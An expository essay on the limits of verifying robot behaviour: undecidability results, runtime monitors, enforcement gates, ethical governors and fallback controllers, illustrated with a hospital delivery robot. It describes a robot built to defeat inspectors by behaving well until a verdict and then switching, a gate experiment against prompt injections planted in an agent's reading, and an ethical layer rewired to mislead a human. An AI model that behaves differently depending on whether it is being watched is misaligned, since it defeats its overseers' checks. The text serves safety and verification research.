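Corollary 2 removes the memory limit, so A can call any P-module that eventually answers, however large it is. The proof then no longer requires the module to be feasible, so no P-module is always right. The robot must still wait for the module's answer, which the 2021 model permits because it requires only that each cycle finish in finite time and assumes that the robots' hardware is fast enough. The delivery robot, with 100 milliseconds per cycle, could not wait for a module that takes an hour.

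### Why "algorithmic or otherwise"

Van Leeuwen and Wiedermann state that no module of the required kind exists, "algorithmic or otherwise". This claim is stronger than their halting-based theorem, which shows only that no *algorithm* can judge every robot. An oracle is a black box that returns correct answers by unspecified means. One that reported which Turing machines halt could judge the robots in that proof.

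Lemma 1 assumes only that the module always answers yes or no, that it always gives the same answer to the same question, and that a robot can call it. How the module works does not matter, so a committee of ethicists that met these conditions would count as a P-module, and the robot would defeat it in the same way.

The third condition limits what "otherwise" covers. Pérez-Acle includes a standard result that shows why. With an oracle for the halting problem, a checker can decide for every ordinary program whether it will ever perform a forbidden action. But no checker with that oracle can decide which programs halt if the programs can consult it too. Likewise, Lemma 1 does not apply when only the observer can consult the oracle, because no robot could then carry out step 2.

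Keeping the module secret helps less if the module is an algorithm. The module has to be right about every valid program, whether or not anyone has written it, and one of those programs contains a copy of the module if the copy fits in the robot's memory.

Randomizing the module does not help either. Suppose the module returns yes with probability p each time someone asks about A's instruction to another A, and that calls are independent. The robot sends the opposite of what its own call returned, so the observer's answer is right only if the two calls gave different answers. This happens with probability 2p(1 − p), which is at most one half. Van Leeuwen and Wiedermann's theorem covers only deterministic modules, but a randomized one would do no better than a coin toss in this case.

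### A tester who chooses the situations

An inspector could test a robot instead of predicting what it will do. In their 2022 paper, Wiedermann and van Leeuwen consider a tester called a P-verifier, which has the robot's complete program and can also experiment on the robot. In each round, the verifier presents a situation of its choice and observes the response. After finitely many rounds, it stops and answers yes or no to a question that is again about the whole program. The robot can follow the verifier's progress, including the verdict.

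Theorem 2 of the 2022 paper states that if P is regular and non-trivial, as the paper defines those terms, no P-verifier of any kind is right about every robot. Like the proof of the paper's halting-based theorem, this proof combines working robots with idle ones, but the switch between them depends on the verifier's verdict instead of a Turing machine, so the robots do not need to be as powerful as Turing machines.

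For the property "never pushes a person", the robot stands still throughout the test. If the verdict is yes, it then switches to behaviour that pushes someone in at least one of its possible runs, so it violates the property. If the verdict is no, it stands still forever and so satisfies the property.

The property "keeps returning to ward 4, for ever" needs the reverse construction, because standing still would violate it. The robot does its rounds during the test, then stops work permanently if the verdict is yes and carries on otherwise, so both verdicts are again wrong.

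An inspector who reads the program would see that the robot's conduct depends on her verdict. But she still has to say yes or no to whether the robot will comply, and either answer will be wrong because the robot will do the opposite. She could truthfully report that the robot will comply if and only if she says it won't, but that is not a valid verdict in the model.

The argument for a "no" verdict has a gap. A robot satisfies P only if *all* its possible runs do, including those in which the verifier chooses a different test. If another test would have led to a verdict of yes, the robot would have gone to work in that run and might have pushed someone, so the verdict of no would be correct after all. Wiedermann and van Leeuwen close the gap by requiring a verifier to give the same verdict on a robot whichever test it chooses. They call this requirement "quite strong", but add that it is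 the only one to make if verifiers are to be reliable.

Whether a robot satisfies P is a fixed fact about the robot, so a verifier that is right after every test always gives the same verdict on it and meets the requirement. The requirement therefore does not weaken the claim that no verifier is always right. But it is strong for real tests, which do not meet it. One inspector spends an hour with visitors who step aside and finds no fault, while another happens to block the robot's path and finds that it pushes people. Such tests can be well worth doing, and the theorem shows only that they cannot be infallible.

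The proof also requires the robot to learn the verdict. If the inspector keeps the verdict secret, this particular robot cannot respond to it, but a short test is still inconclusive. *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (2026), a more recent preprint about software agents, makes an argument that does not involve a verdict. It describes a safe agent that passes through every context possible within fixed limits. A verifier that can only run the agent must observe all of these contexts before declaring it safe, because it cannot rule out misbehaviour in a context it has not observed. But if the verifier can read the agent's description, the agent computes each action in polynomial time, and the limits stay fixed, the problem is in PSPACE. This means a computer can solve it with polynomial memory, though perhaps not quickly.

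### The conclusions for ethical and legal conduct

Van Leeuwen and Wiedermann apply their theorem to ethics in Corollary 3, which states that no feasible deterministic module always correctly decides whether one robot's action towards another is ethical. To show that ethical conduct is non-trivial, they use a version of the trolley problem in which a robot must go left or right. They assume that the observer judges left ethical and right unethical, and that telling another robot which way to go has the same moral status as going that way. They also assume that the observer cannot call the options equal or decline to judge. They use the example of incitement to draw a similar conclusion about legality.

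Their practical advice is either to avoid the need to verify non-trivial properties or to limit the programs that robots may run. They also argue that laws for robots should leave no room for meaningful alternative opinions, and give the rules of chess as an example of well-designed rules. But a property can be non-trivial by their definition even when the rules are clear. The rules of chess leave no doubt about which moves are legal, but a player can still make an illegal one. If one robot could tell another to make such a move, the property "tells others only to make legal moves" would be non-trivial.

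Brcic and Yampolskiy conclude, more modestly, that results of this type rule out 100% guarantees. The proofs support little more than that, since each constructs only one robot that a given module or verifier misjudges.

Van Leeuwen and Wiedermann also conclude that their results rule out ethical governors, a term that comes from the roboticist Ronald Arkin. *Towards Verifiably Ethical Robot Behaviour* (2015) describes Arkin's governor as a component that evaluates a robot's plan before the robot carries it out, and prohibits the plan if it violates an ethical constraint. In 2021, van Leeuwen and Wiedermann wrote that observers cannot in general rely on a governor, by which they meant an effective way to verify that robots' interactions are always ethical. In 2022, they made the stronger claim that their results exclude governors that keep robots from acting unethically while the robots work.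 They instead recommend methods that make a robot correct by construction.

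## The case that a run can be checked where a program cannot

A runtime monitor does not need the robot's program. A monitor for "never pushes a person" reads only what the robot senses and does, and its verdict is "?" until the robot pushes someone and false afterwards. It may be impossible to certify the delivery robot that starts pushing visitors once its simulated Turing machine halts, but the monitor's verdicts on that robot are correct whether or not the machine halts.

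Researchers in runtime verification build on this difference by studying which properties a monitor can decide from the part of a run it has observed, assuming its readings are accurate.

### Good and bad prefixes

After n cycles, a monitor has read the first n pairs of situation and response. These pairs form a finite sequence u, called a prefix. A complete run that begins with u has the form uw, where w is the infinite sequence of pairs that follows. If P is the property, uw ∈ P means that the complete run is acceptable.

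- u is a *good prefix* if uw ∈ P for every infinite continuation w. The run will satisfy P whatever happens next.
- u is a *bad prefix* if uw ∉ P for every infinite continuation w. Nothing that happens next can repair the run.

The monitor returns true on a good prefix, false on a bad one and "?" on any other. A verdict of true or false is permanent, because every continuation of a bad prefix is also bad, and the same holds for good prefixes.

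The robot's program does not appear in these definitions, so the monitor never has to work out what the program will do. But unless the engineers have built knowledge of the robot into the monitor, w ranges over all continuations, including ones the robot would never produce.

We can now define three classes of property exactly:

- P is a *safety property* if every run outside P has a bad prefix.
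- P is a *co-safety property* if every run in P has a good prefix.
- P is *monitorable* if every prefix u has a finite continuation v (possibly empty) such that uv is good or bad.

The third definition does not promise a verdict. It requires only that, however long the monitor has been running, a verdict is still possible.

### Why safety properties are monitorable and some duties are not

Bollig shows that every safety property P is monitorable. If every continuation of a prefix u satisfies P, then u is good and we already have a verdict. Otherwise, some continuation w gives a run uw that violates P. Since P is a safety property, uw has a bad prefix x. If x is no longer than u, then u begins with x, so u is bad too. If x is longer than u, then x = uv for some finite v, so u can still be extended to a bad prefix. The same argument works for co-safety properties with "good" and "bad" exchanged.

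For "never pushes a person", the robot could always drive into someone in the next cycle, and the monitor would then return false.

Now take the property "returns to the charger infinitely often". Let c be a cycle that the robot spends at the charger and d a cycle that it spends elsewhere. After any prefix u, the run uccc… satisfies the property and the run uddd… violates it. So no prefix is good or bad, and the monitor returns "?" for ever, even if the robot has returned to the charger 10,000 times or stayed away for a year.

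Ordinary requirements often have this form. Bauer's *Monitorability of ω-regular languages* (2010) gives an example: every request will eventually be answered. Amjad, van Glabbeek and O'Connor use nearly the same example in *The Infinite, in Finite Time* (2026) and conclude that no monitor will ever be useful for it.

Some monitorable properties are neither safety nor co-safety properties. One example is "delivers something at some point, or never leaves the pharmacy". It is monitorable because a delivery is always still possible and would satisfy the property whatever the robot did next. A robot that leaves and wanders forever, delivering nothing, violates the property but produces no bad prefix, so this is not a safety property. It is not a co-safety property either, because a robot that stays in the pharmacy forever satisfies it without producing a good prefix.

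Software can determine whether a finite-state property is monitorable, though perhaps not efficiently. Engineers often write such properties in linear temporal logic (LTL), which has operators for "always", "eventually", "next" and "until". Bauer argues that polynomial memory is enough, even when the property is an LTL formula. Bollig gives that bound only for properties written as automata, and gives an upper bound of exponential memory for LTL formulas.

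### A monitor for a ten-minute rule

Suppose the hospital requires the robot to deliver every load within 10 minutes of picking it up. At 10 cycles a second, 10 minutes is 6,000 cycles. The robot carries one load at a time, and the monitor sees each pickup and delivery. It is an automaton with three kinds of state:

- **Waiting.** The robot has no load. A pickup moves the monitor to Carrying and sets a counter to 6,000.
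- **Carrying.** A delivery moves the monitor back to Waiting. In any other cycle the counter goes down by one, and if it reaches zero the monitor moves to Late.
- **Late.** The monitor stays here whatever happens.

The verdict is "?" in Waiting and Carrying, and false in Late. The table shows two runs in which the robot picks up a load in cycle 1,000. In the first, it delivers the load after seven minutes. In the second, a blocked corridor makes it deliver the load 30 seconds too late.

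| Cycle | Prompt run | Verdict | Late run | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 999 | Waiting | ? | Waiting | ? |
| 1,000 | Pickup: Carrying, 6,000 left | ? | Pickup: Carrying, 6,000 left | ? |
| 5,200 | Delivery: Waiting | ? | Carrying, 1,800 left | ? |
| 6,999 | Waiting | ? | Carrying, 1 left | ? |
| 7,000 | Waiting | ? | Late | false |
| 7,300 | Waiting | ? | Delivery: still Late | false |

The monitor never returns true for the prompt run, because the robot may be late with its next load. If the hospital asked about a single load and started the monitor at the pickup, the monitor would return true after an on-time delivery, and every run would get a verdict of true or false within 6,000 cycles. This single-load property is both a safety and a co-safety property.

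The monitor has 6,002 states: Waiting, Late, and one for each of the 6,000 values the counter can have in Carrying. Its state therefore fits in 13 bits. After a year of continuous work the run is 315 million cycles long, and the monitor still needs only 13 bits because it never rereads earlier cycles.

An engineer can write this monitor by hand. For properties in LTL, software can construct one, as Ferrando and Cardoso (2021) explain in *Towards Partial Monitoring*:

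1. Translate the property into an automaton that accepts exactly the infinite runs that satisfy it, and its negation into a second automaton.
2. In each automaton, find the states from which it could still accept some infinite run.
3. Use those states to judge finite prefixes. The first automaton now accepts a prefix if some continuation satisfies the property, and the second accepts it if some continuation violates the property.
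4. Make both automata deterministic and run them side by side. If both accept the prefix, the verdict is "?". If only the first does, the verdict is true, and if only the second does, it is false.

In the worst case, the number of states is doubly exponential in the length of the formula, so a complicated rule may produce an unusably large monitor. But the engineers build the monitor before the robot starts. Ciccone, Dagnino and Ferrando (2022), in *Ain't No Stoppin' Us Monitoring Now*, tested monitors for a large set of random formulas and found that processing one event took a constant time of about 0.001 milliseconds, which is 1/100,000 of the delivery robot's cycle.

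### Several acceptable actions

In the blocked corridor, the robot may pass left, pass right or stop. Having several acceptable actions does not make the rule harder to monitor, because the monitor does not have to predict or rank the robot's choice. In the monitor's automaton, three arrows lead from the current state to states with the verdict "?", and the arrow for pushing leads to false. If the hospital decides that reversing is acceptable too, the engineers add a fourth arrow to a "?" state.

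Alternatives can also create different obligations. Suppose the robot must either deliver a load within 10 minutes or return it to the pharmacy within 15. The counter now starts at 9,000, and the monitor has one branch for a delivery and another for a return. If the robot delivers after 12 minutes, the verdict becomes false at once, because the robot no longer has the load to return. This monitor needs 14 bits instead of 13.

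Amjad and colleagues prove that "P or Q" is monitorable whenever P and Q both are. Since P is monitorable, any prefix can be extended until it is good or bad for P. If it is good for P, it is good for "P or Q". If it is bad for P, it can be extended further until it is good or bad for Q. If it is then good for Q, it is good for "P or Q". If it is bad for Q, it is bad for both properties and therefore for "P or Q".

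The result covers any finite number of alternatives, but not infinitely many. For each number n, "visits the charger at most n times" is a safety property, because visit n + 1 violates it. If we accept a run that satisfies this for at least one n, we get "visits the charger only finitely often", which cannot be confirmed or ruled out from any prefix. A single unmonitorable alternative can also make the combined property unmonitorable. "Stops in the second cycle or returns to the charger infinitely often" is an example, because if the robot doesn't stop in the second cycle, the property depends only on whether it returns to the charger infinitely often.

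The engineers also have to build a single monitor for the whole rule. If they run one monitor for each alternative and combine the verdicts, the result can be "?" when the correct verdict is already true. For example, every run satisfies "moves at some point or stands still at some point", so the correct verdict is true from the start, but separate monitors for the two halves both start at "?".

### Deadlines for open-ended duties

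The obvious remedy for "eventually" is to say by when. Colledanchise, Cicala and colleagues (2021), in *Formalizing the Execution Context of Behavior Trees for Runtime Verification*, did this for a service robot controlled by a behaviour tree, a diagram of conditions and actions that determines which task the robot carries out at each moment. The robot had to travel to a destination and, if its battery fell below 30%, interrupt the journey to recharge. They wanted to check two requirements:

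- The battery must never fall below 20%.
- Whenever the battery falls below 30% during the journey, the robot must eventually go to the charging station.

The first is a safety property. The second is not monitorable, since the robot could always set off just after monitoring ends. Colledanchise and colleagues therefore required the robot to set off within a fixed number of ticks, the regular signals that drive the behaviour tree.

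The monitor reads the messages between the robot's software components. Once it detects that the robot is travelling, it waits for a battery reading. If the reading is above 30%, it waits for the next one. Otherwise, it starts a countdown of the permitted number of ticks. If the command to go to the charging station comes before the countdown reaches zero, the monitor returns to its initial state. If not, it enters an error state. It checks only that the software issues the command, not that the robot arrives.

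To test it in simulation, they planted a bug that made the robot carry on towards its destination until the battery was down to 20%, and the monitor entered its error state. On a physical R1 humanoid robot, they tested only the 20% rule. Someone repeatedly used a joypad to steer the robot away from the charging station until the battery fell to 19%, and the monitor reported the violation. The experiments show that engineers can derive such monitors from requirements and connect them to real robot software, but because the experiments were staged demonstrations, they give no error rates.

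Adding a deadline also changes the property. If the limit is 30 seconds and the robot sets off after 31, it violates the new rule but satisfies the old one, which had no deadline. This hardly matters for a battery, since the robot needs to recharge before the battery is empty anyway. But somebody has to choose the limit, and if it is too short, the check will reject runs that the hospital would have accepted.

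The monitor also needs its own clock to detect that time has passed. Bollig points out that a monitor that changes state only when it reads an event cannot react when no events arrive. The monitor for the ten-minute rule counts cycles, so if the robot's program crashes and stops sending events, the counter stops and the verdict stays at "?". The timer in the behaviour-tree study has the same weakness if the ticks stop.

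Bollig proves that a rule of the form "at every moment, ψ holds" is monitorable if ψ concerns only the present and the past, including when events happened. This covers many deadlines, including the ten-minute rule, which we can write as "at every moment, the robot has carried its current load for at most 10 minutes". But no algorithm can decide, for every property written as an automaton with clocks, whether it is monitorable. This undecidability does not affect a monitor for a known deadline.

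### When no verdict can come any more

Some properties can be monitored at first but not after certain events. Theorists call a prefix *ugly* if no continuation of it is good or bad. After such a prefix, an ordinary monitor keeps returning "?", which looks the same as a "?" that might still change.

Ferrando and Cardoso add a fourth verdict, "give up", for ugly prefixes. Their method works on a finished monitor. For each state with the verdict "?", software checks whether any path leads to a state with the verdict true or false. If none does, it changes the "?" to "give up". A monitor that reaches a "give up" state can shut down, which frees memory and computing time.

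They illustrate the method with a simulated rover that inspects a nuclear facility. For the rule that the rover must always eventually inspect tank 1, the verdict is "give up" from the start, and they accept that rewriting the rule is better. The monitor is more useful for a second rule, which requires radiation to stay low until the rover reads a high or medium level. After a high reading, the rover must at some point go to a decontamination area, so the monitor can still reach true. After a medium reading, the rover must keep inspecting the tanks for ever, so the monitor gives up.

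Ciccone and colleagues supply the theory behind this. For any property P, they take the smallest safety property that contains P and the largest co-safety property inside P. The first has the same bad prefixes as P, and the second has the same good prefixes. Two ordinary monitors, one for each property, therefore find every definite verdict possible for P. If the safety monitor returns true, the verdict for P can no longer be false, and if the co-safety monitor returns false, the verdict for P can no longer be true.

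Suppose that the delivery robot must either start in delivery mode and deliver something at some point, or start in patrol mode and pass ward 4 infinitely often. The smallest safety property containing this is "starts in delivery or patrol mode". The largest co-safety property inside it is "starts in delivery mode and delivers something at some point". The combined monitor gives these verdicts:

| What the robot has done so far | Verdict |
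|---|---|
| Started in some other mode | false |
| Started in delivery mode, no delivery yet | ?, and false is no longer possible |
| Started in delivery mode and delivered | true |
| Started in patrol mode | give up |

Another response is to return provisional verdicts, which the monitor may later withdraw. Amjad and colleagues describe a version that judges each prefix as if the run had ended there, but they object that it can give arbitrary answers. For "returns to the charger infinitely often", the provisional verdict would be true if the robot was at the charger in the latest cycle and false otherwise, however regular its visits were. A monitor that answers "give up" gives the hospital less information but never misleads it.

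### Rival definitions of "monitorable"

Theorists disagree about which properties are monitorable. Aceto, Achilleos and colleagues (2019) argue in *An Operational Guide to Monitorability* that the definitions differ in what they require of a monitor. Every definition requires a monitor's definite verdicts to be correct, and the less a definition requires beyond that, the more properties count as monitorable. Amjad and colleagues have since arranged several of the definitions in a hierarchy and checked all their proofs with a proof assistant, a program that verifies each step.

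The main definitions differ in which runs may go without a verdict for ever:

| Definition | Runs that may never receive a verdict | Example that fails the stricter definitions above it |
|---|---|---|
| Strong | None | "Delivers this load within 10 minutes" |
| Safety only | Only runs that satisfy the property | "Never pushes a person" |
| Classical | Runs of either kind, but a verdict must always remain possible | "Never pushes a person, and delivers something at some point" |
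| Weak | Runs of either kind, as long as at least one prefix settles the property | The rule about delivery and patrol modes |

The classical definition is the same as the definition of "monitorable" given above.

The third example has the same form as one from Aceto and colleagues, who note that it is monitorable on the definition usually credited to Pnueli and Zaks but not on Schneider's or on Viswanathan and Kim's. A verdict always remains possible, because the robot could always push someone and produce the verdict false. But a robot that harms nobody and never delivers anything also violates the rule, and no monitor will ever report that violation.

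The classical definition also admits some properties for which a monitor is of little use. One example is "returns to the charger infinitely often, or someone presses the emergency stop at some point". This property is monitorable in the classical sense because someone could always press the button, which would satisfy it. But the monitor can never determine whether the robot returns to the charger infinitely often. Amjad and colleagues use the same construction to show that the classical definition admits properties that are not finite combinations of safety and co-safety properties.

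Viswanathan and Kim's definition is much stricter. It admits only safety properties whose violations are recursively enumerable, meaning that a program can list all the bad prefixes. A monitor that must catch every violation has to catch each one after finitely many cycles, so every violating run needs a bad prefix. Since a monitor is a program, it must also be able to recognise the bad prefixes. If a program can list them, the monitor can run that program alongside the robot and return false when any prefix of the run so far appears on the list.

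The second step excludes some safety properties. Suppose the robot can display whole numbers on a screen, and we have numbered all Turing machines. "Never displays the number of a machine that halts" qualifies, because the monitor can simulate each machine whose number appears and return false if one of them halts, though this may happen years after the robot displayed the number. "Never displays the number of a machine that runs forever" is also a safety property, since nothing can undo a forbidden display. But no program can confirm every violation, because it would have to confirm that machines never halt. So besides seeing the whole run, we must be able to compute whether what we have seen is a violation. We always can for finite-state properties, such as the ten-minute rule and the rule against pushing.

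The argument is convincing if a monitor's job is to catch every violation. It is less convincing as an account of monitoring in general, because it excludes properties such as "delivers to ward 4 at some point", even though a monitor can confirm every success. A hospital would be wise to require that rules protecting people be safety properties, and to accept a weaker guarantee for the robot's errands.

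The definitions also depend on whether a run may end. Aceto and colleagues allow runs to stop at any point, for example when someone switches the robot off. A monitor that must give every run a correct definite verdict then needs one for the run that ends before the first cycle. Verdicts are permanent, so the monitor must give every longer run the same verdict. That verdict can be correct for every run only if all runs have the property or none do. The ten-minute rule for a single load therefore no longer belongs in the top row of the table if the robot can stop for good before the deadline and the monitor receives no further signal.

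### What monitoring leaves open

Even a perfect monitor for "never pushes a person" cannot certify the robot, no matter how long it has returned "?". The hospital may reasonably take three faultless years as evidence that the robot is well made, but that is an inference from experience, not part of the monitor's verdict.

The verdict "false" may also come too late. For "never pushes a person", it comes when the robot hits someone. A monitor with a model of the robot's brakes could detect that the robot can no longer stop in time, but the visitor might still jump aside, so a strictly correct monitor would have to keep returning "?" until contact. The hospital can get an earlier warning by choosing a stricter rule, such as "never moves faster than walking pace within two metres of a person", which the robot will usually violate before it hurts anyone. Preventing the violation requires a component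 that can block the robot's commands.

Finally, some properties compare runs. Suppose a patient's origin must not affect how quickly the robot brings pain relief. If the robot serves two similar patients of different origin on the same morning, and one waits 8 minutes and the other 40, a monitor can compare the two waits because both are in the same run. But if the robot serves only one patient, the monitor has no second wait to compare. How long the robot would have taken to serve a patient who differed only in origin depends on another run, which the monitor never observes.

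Theorists call such requirements hyperproperties. Ciccone and colleagues define them as properties of sets of runs, which an observer judges from a finite set of prefixes rather than a single prefix. An inspector could put two copies of the delivery robot through simulated mornings that differ only in the patient's origin. If the rule requires identical behaviour and the robots are deterministic, any difference between their outputs establishes a violation. If the outputs agree, she has found no violation for that pair of mornings, but the robot might still discriminate on another.

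## The case for supervising actions or restricting the robot

Engineers can prevent a push, rather than report it afterwards, by adding a component that can refuse the planner's commands before they reach the motors. Alternatively, they can build only robots whose programs they know how to verify. Neither approach requires anyone to judge an arbitrary robot. Van Leeuwen and Wiedermann recommend the second and deny that the first can work in general.

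### Halting a program before a bad step

The theory of components that refuse commands comes from computer security, where the problem is how to run an untrusted program. Schneider (2000), in *Enforceable Security Policies*, considers mechanisms that monitor a program step by step and terminate it if its next step would violate a policy. One example policy forbids a program from sending messages after it has read a file. The mechanism uses an automaton with two states, "no file read" and "file read". Before each step, it checks whether the automaton's current state has an arrow for that step. If so, the program takes the step and the automaton follows the arrow. If not, the mechanism terminates the program. The state "file read" has no arrow for sending, so the program cannot send messages after reading a file.

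A hospital could use the same automaton for a rule that a robot may not enter the kitchen once it has been in an isolation ward.

Such a mechanism has access only to the current run so far, and it must reject a bad run after finitely many steps. Schneider shows that it can therefore enforce only safety properties. It cannot enforce equal treatment of patients, because that depends on runs that did not happen. It also cannot enforce "keeps returning to ward 4", because the robot could always return later, so a violation is never certain.

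Some safety properties also cannot be enforced by stopping the robot. Schneider's example is a rule that nobody may wait for a resource for more than a fixed number of seconds. Time keeps passing after the program is terminated, so the wait continues. The ten-minute delivery rule has the same problem. A monitor can detect that a load is late, but a robot that is still two floors away after nine minutes and 59 seconds will be late whether or not anyone switches it off. If the hospital counted the robot's own cycles instead of minutes, switching it off in time would satisfy the rule, but the patient would still not have the medicine.

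Basin et al. (2012) refine the theory by separating actions that a mechanism can prevent from actions that it can only observe. In each pair (s, b), a component in front of the robot's motors can change the behaviour b but can only observe the situation s. It cannot enforce "is never within half a metre of a person", because a visitor can walk up to the robot. It could enforce "never drives while a person is within half a metre" if the robot could stop instantly.

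The mechanism must also see every relevant step, and the program must not be able to tamper with it. The first condition is easy to underestimate because, as Schneider points out, a system may have many ways to send a message, some of them obscure, and a rule against sending works only if its author has found them all. Similarly, a delivery robot can hurt someone with its wheels, but also by opening a door into them or dropping its load.

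### Analysing, monitoring and rewriting programs

*Computability Classes for Enforcement Mechanisms* (Hamlen, Morrisett and Schneider, 2006) compares three ways to keep an untrusted program within a policy. Static analysis must accept or reject the program in finite time, before the program runs. By definition, it can enforce exactly the policies that are decidable from programs, so it cannot enforce "never pushes a person" on all the robots in van Leeuwen and Wiedermann's halting-based proofs.

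An execution monitor has an easier task because it can wait until the program is about to do something wrong. According to Pérez-Acle's summary of Hamlen and colleagues, a monitor can enforce a policy only if some procedure can confirm every violation. Prohibitions meet this condition.

The third method is to rewrite the program before it runs, so that it cannot violate the policy. Rewriting should be at least as powerful as monitoring, because an engineer can write the monitor into the program. Hamlen and colleagues were therefore surprised to find policies that no rewriting could enforce, although earlier work had counted them as enforceable by monitors. Closer analysis showed that monitors could not enforce them either, and that the earlier work had given only an upper bound on what monitors can do.

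Schneider describes two prototypes, one for Intel's x86 machine code and one for Java's virtual machine. Both rewrite the program to include the automaton's code, leaving out any tests that analysis of the program shows to be unnecessary. The inserted code halts the program whenever the automaton rejects the next step.

The delivery robot starts pushing visitors if its hidden Turing machine halts. Suppose that, just before the motor commands, an engineer inserts code that replaces any push with a stop, and suppose for now that the robot can stop at once. If the Turing machine never halts, the inserted code does nothing. If it halts, the robot stops instead of pushing. The new robot satisfies "never pushes a person" in both cases, and the engineer did not have to solve the halting problem. But it is a different robot, and the theorem about the original one is still true.

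### When may a gate interfere?

A component that blocked every command would prevent every push, so a useful one must also leave acceptable behaviour alone. Gallay and Falcone (2021), in *Decentralized LTL Enforcement*, list three requirements:

- It is *sound* if its output never violates the property.
- It is *transparent* if it changes a step only when that step would lead to a violation.
- It is *optimal* if it then makes the smallest change that avoids the violation.

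The size of a change is the number of basic facts it alters. If the planner proposes to drive forward with the warning light on while a visitor is in the way, an optimal component stops the wheels and leaves the light on.

Gallay and Falcone focus mainly on systems without a central controller, such as a group of robots that must share a rule. Each robot has its own enforcer, and the enforcers exchange messages. In one algorithm, the enforcers compare every possible correction and choose the smallest, but the robots have to wait for one another. In a less demanding algorithm, each enforcer corrects its own robot before communicating, but the enforcers together may change more than necessary.

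Ray (2026), in *What Can Be Enforced?*, determines which policies a gate can enforce soundly and transparently. The gate examines each action of a software agent, such as an email or a bank transfer, before it takes effect, and can allow, block or replace it. Given correct answers to every factual question the policy raises, the gate can enforce a policy that allows at least one run if and only if the policy is a safety property and the gate can recognise which histories have not yet violated it.

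To enforce such a policy, the gate tracks the history and blocks any action that would turn it into a violation. The other half of the proof shows why this works only for safety properties. If a policy is not a safety property, some run violates it even though, after any finite number of steps, the agent could still have complied. A transparent gate must therefore allow every action in that run, so it permits a violation and is not sound.

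Ray's example is the rule that every payment is eventually followed by a confirmation. If the gate allows a payment, the confirmation may never come, but if it blocks the payment, it may interfere with an agent that was about to confirm. A mechanism that could hold the payment until the confirmation arrived could enforce the rule. Robots can rarely do this. A hospital computer can delay an order for medicine until a nurse has signed for it, but a robot can't delay a turn of its wheels until later events show whether it should make the turn.

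People may not be able to analyse a policy even if a gate can apply it step by step. Ray calls a policy non-trivial if it rules out at least one finite behaviour, a different sense from those in van Leeuwen and Wiedermann's theorems. If policies may use two counters that go up and down and can be tested for zero, no algorithm can decide for every policy whether it is non-trivial in Ray's sense. An algorithm can decide this with polynomial memory if the counters only go up and the gate compares them only with fixed limits. Such policies can express a daily spending cap or a limit on how many doses a robot may take from the pharmacy.

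Ray also measured what gates cost in practice. A software agent went through 949 test episodes in which an attacker might plant instructions in the material it read. The gates used language models to judge its actions:

| | Successful attacks | Share of calls blocked | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| No gate | 45 | – | 25.4% |
| Lighter gate | 30 | 12% | 24.3% |
| Stricter gate | 4 | 78% | 18.0% |

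The stricter gate stopped most attacks, but the agent also completed almost a third fewer tasks. The lighter gate's effect on attacks was not statistically significant. In a separate comparison of 389 paired runs, 34 attacks succeeded only without the stricter gate and five succeeded only with it. Blocking an action changes what the agent does next, and sometimes what it does instead is worse. These rates reflect how hard it is to judge the meaning of an email, so they would not apply to a robot's brakes, but blocking a robot's action would probably also change what it does next. For example, a delivery robot that a gate stops in one corridor may try another, where it meets more people.

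### A governor that tests each proposed action

Ronald Arkin's ethical governor is a gate of this kind for ethical rules. In the delivery robot's cycle of 100 milliseconds, it might work like this:

1. The planner finishes after 60 milliseconds and proposes a motor command.
2. The governor predicts the command's immediate effect from the current sensor readings.
3. It compares the prediction with a list of constraints, such as the rule against pushing.
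4. It passes the command on if no constraint forbids it, and otherwise sends "stop".

The governor can check a proposal without any information about how the planner produced it. But the check takes up part of every cycle, and its reliability is limited by the accuracy of the governor's prediction and the quality of its list.

In *Machine Ethics*, Winfield, Michael and colleagues credit Arkin with the first practical proposal for an ethical governor and note that he did not test it on real robots. Arkin and two colleagues later built a robot that has a governor and sits in on conversations between a patient and a healthcare advisor. The robot can sense how loudly the patient speaks, whether the patient stands up to leave, and whether the advisor asks the patient to take a medicine. The researchers tried it in four staged scenarios. In one, the robot could warn the advisor that the patient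 had previously reacted badly to the medicine.

This governor supervises people as well as the robot, and it has to raise an alert when something is wrong. A component that can only block commands could not do that, and it could not carry out a rescue either. It can keep a robot from pushing a visitor into an open lift shaft, but if a visitor is about to walk into the shaft and the planner proposes to do nothing, something has to generate a better proposal, because blocking that one does not help.

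Vanderelst and Winfield (2016), in *The Dark Side of Ethical Robots*, added such a component, which they call an ethical layer, to a small humanoid robot. A second robot of the same kind played the part of a human. The human had to walk to one of two buttons on the floor of a laboratory arena, one of which brought a reward and the other a penalty. Only the first robot received the information about which was which. About once a second, its ethical layer did the following:

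1. It generated five options: do nothing, walk to the left or right button, or point at the left or right button.
2. It predicted where both robots would end up under each option. It assumed that the human would keep going in the same direction unless the robot pointed at a button, in which case the human would go there.
3. It gave each option a score between 0 and 1, which rose with the human's final distance from the wrong button.
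4. If the best and worst scores differed by more than 0.2, it made the robot carry out the best option.

Ending on the wrong button gave a score of about 0.08, and ending a metre away from it gave more than 0.99. The robot waved its arms and pointed at the right button when the human headed for the wrong one, and did not interfere otherwise. Vanderelst and Winfield show three runs of each case.

These runs show that a robot can predict, compare and intervene quickly enough to be useful. They provide little evidence of how it would deal with people, because the proxy human was programmed to follow the robot's pointing, just as the prediction assumed. A real visitor might ignore the robot or stop to ask why it was pointing. Winfield and colleagues knew of only five experimental demonstrations of ethical robots, including Arkin's healthcare robot and work by Winfield's own group, and described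 all five as proofs of concept with very limited ethics.

Vanderelst and Winfield then changed one line of the program. When the score depended on the robot's own position instead of the human's, the robot took the reward for itself. When they reversed the sign of the human's score, it directed the human to the wrong button. The predictions that let the layer prevent harm also let it cause harm, so anyone who can edit the layer can turn it against the people it protects. Vanderelst and Winfield conclude that engineering cannot prevent such misuse and that legislation is needed to do so.

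### A fallback controller that takes over in time

A governor that looks only at a command's immediate effect will intervene too late if the robot is heavy. At 1.5 metres per second, the delivery robot cannot stop within one cycle. Engineers often deal with this by using the Simplex design, which gives the robot two controllers. A sophisticated, unverified controller performs the robot's task, while a simple, verified one only brings the robot safely to a halt. A switch selects which one controls the motors in each cycle.

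The switch has to hand control to the simple controller while that controller can still succeed. Suppose the robot is moving at 1.5 metres per second and brakes at 1 metre per second squared. The sensor readings may be 0.1 seconds old, the computation takes 0.1 seconds and the brakes need another 0.1 seconds to take hold. The robot travels 0.45 metres during these 0.3 seconds. It then needs v²/2a = 1.5²/2 = 1.125 metres to stop, for a total of 1.575 metres.

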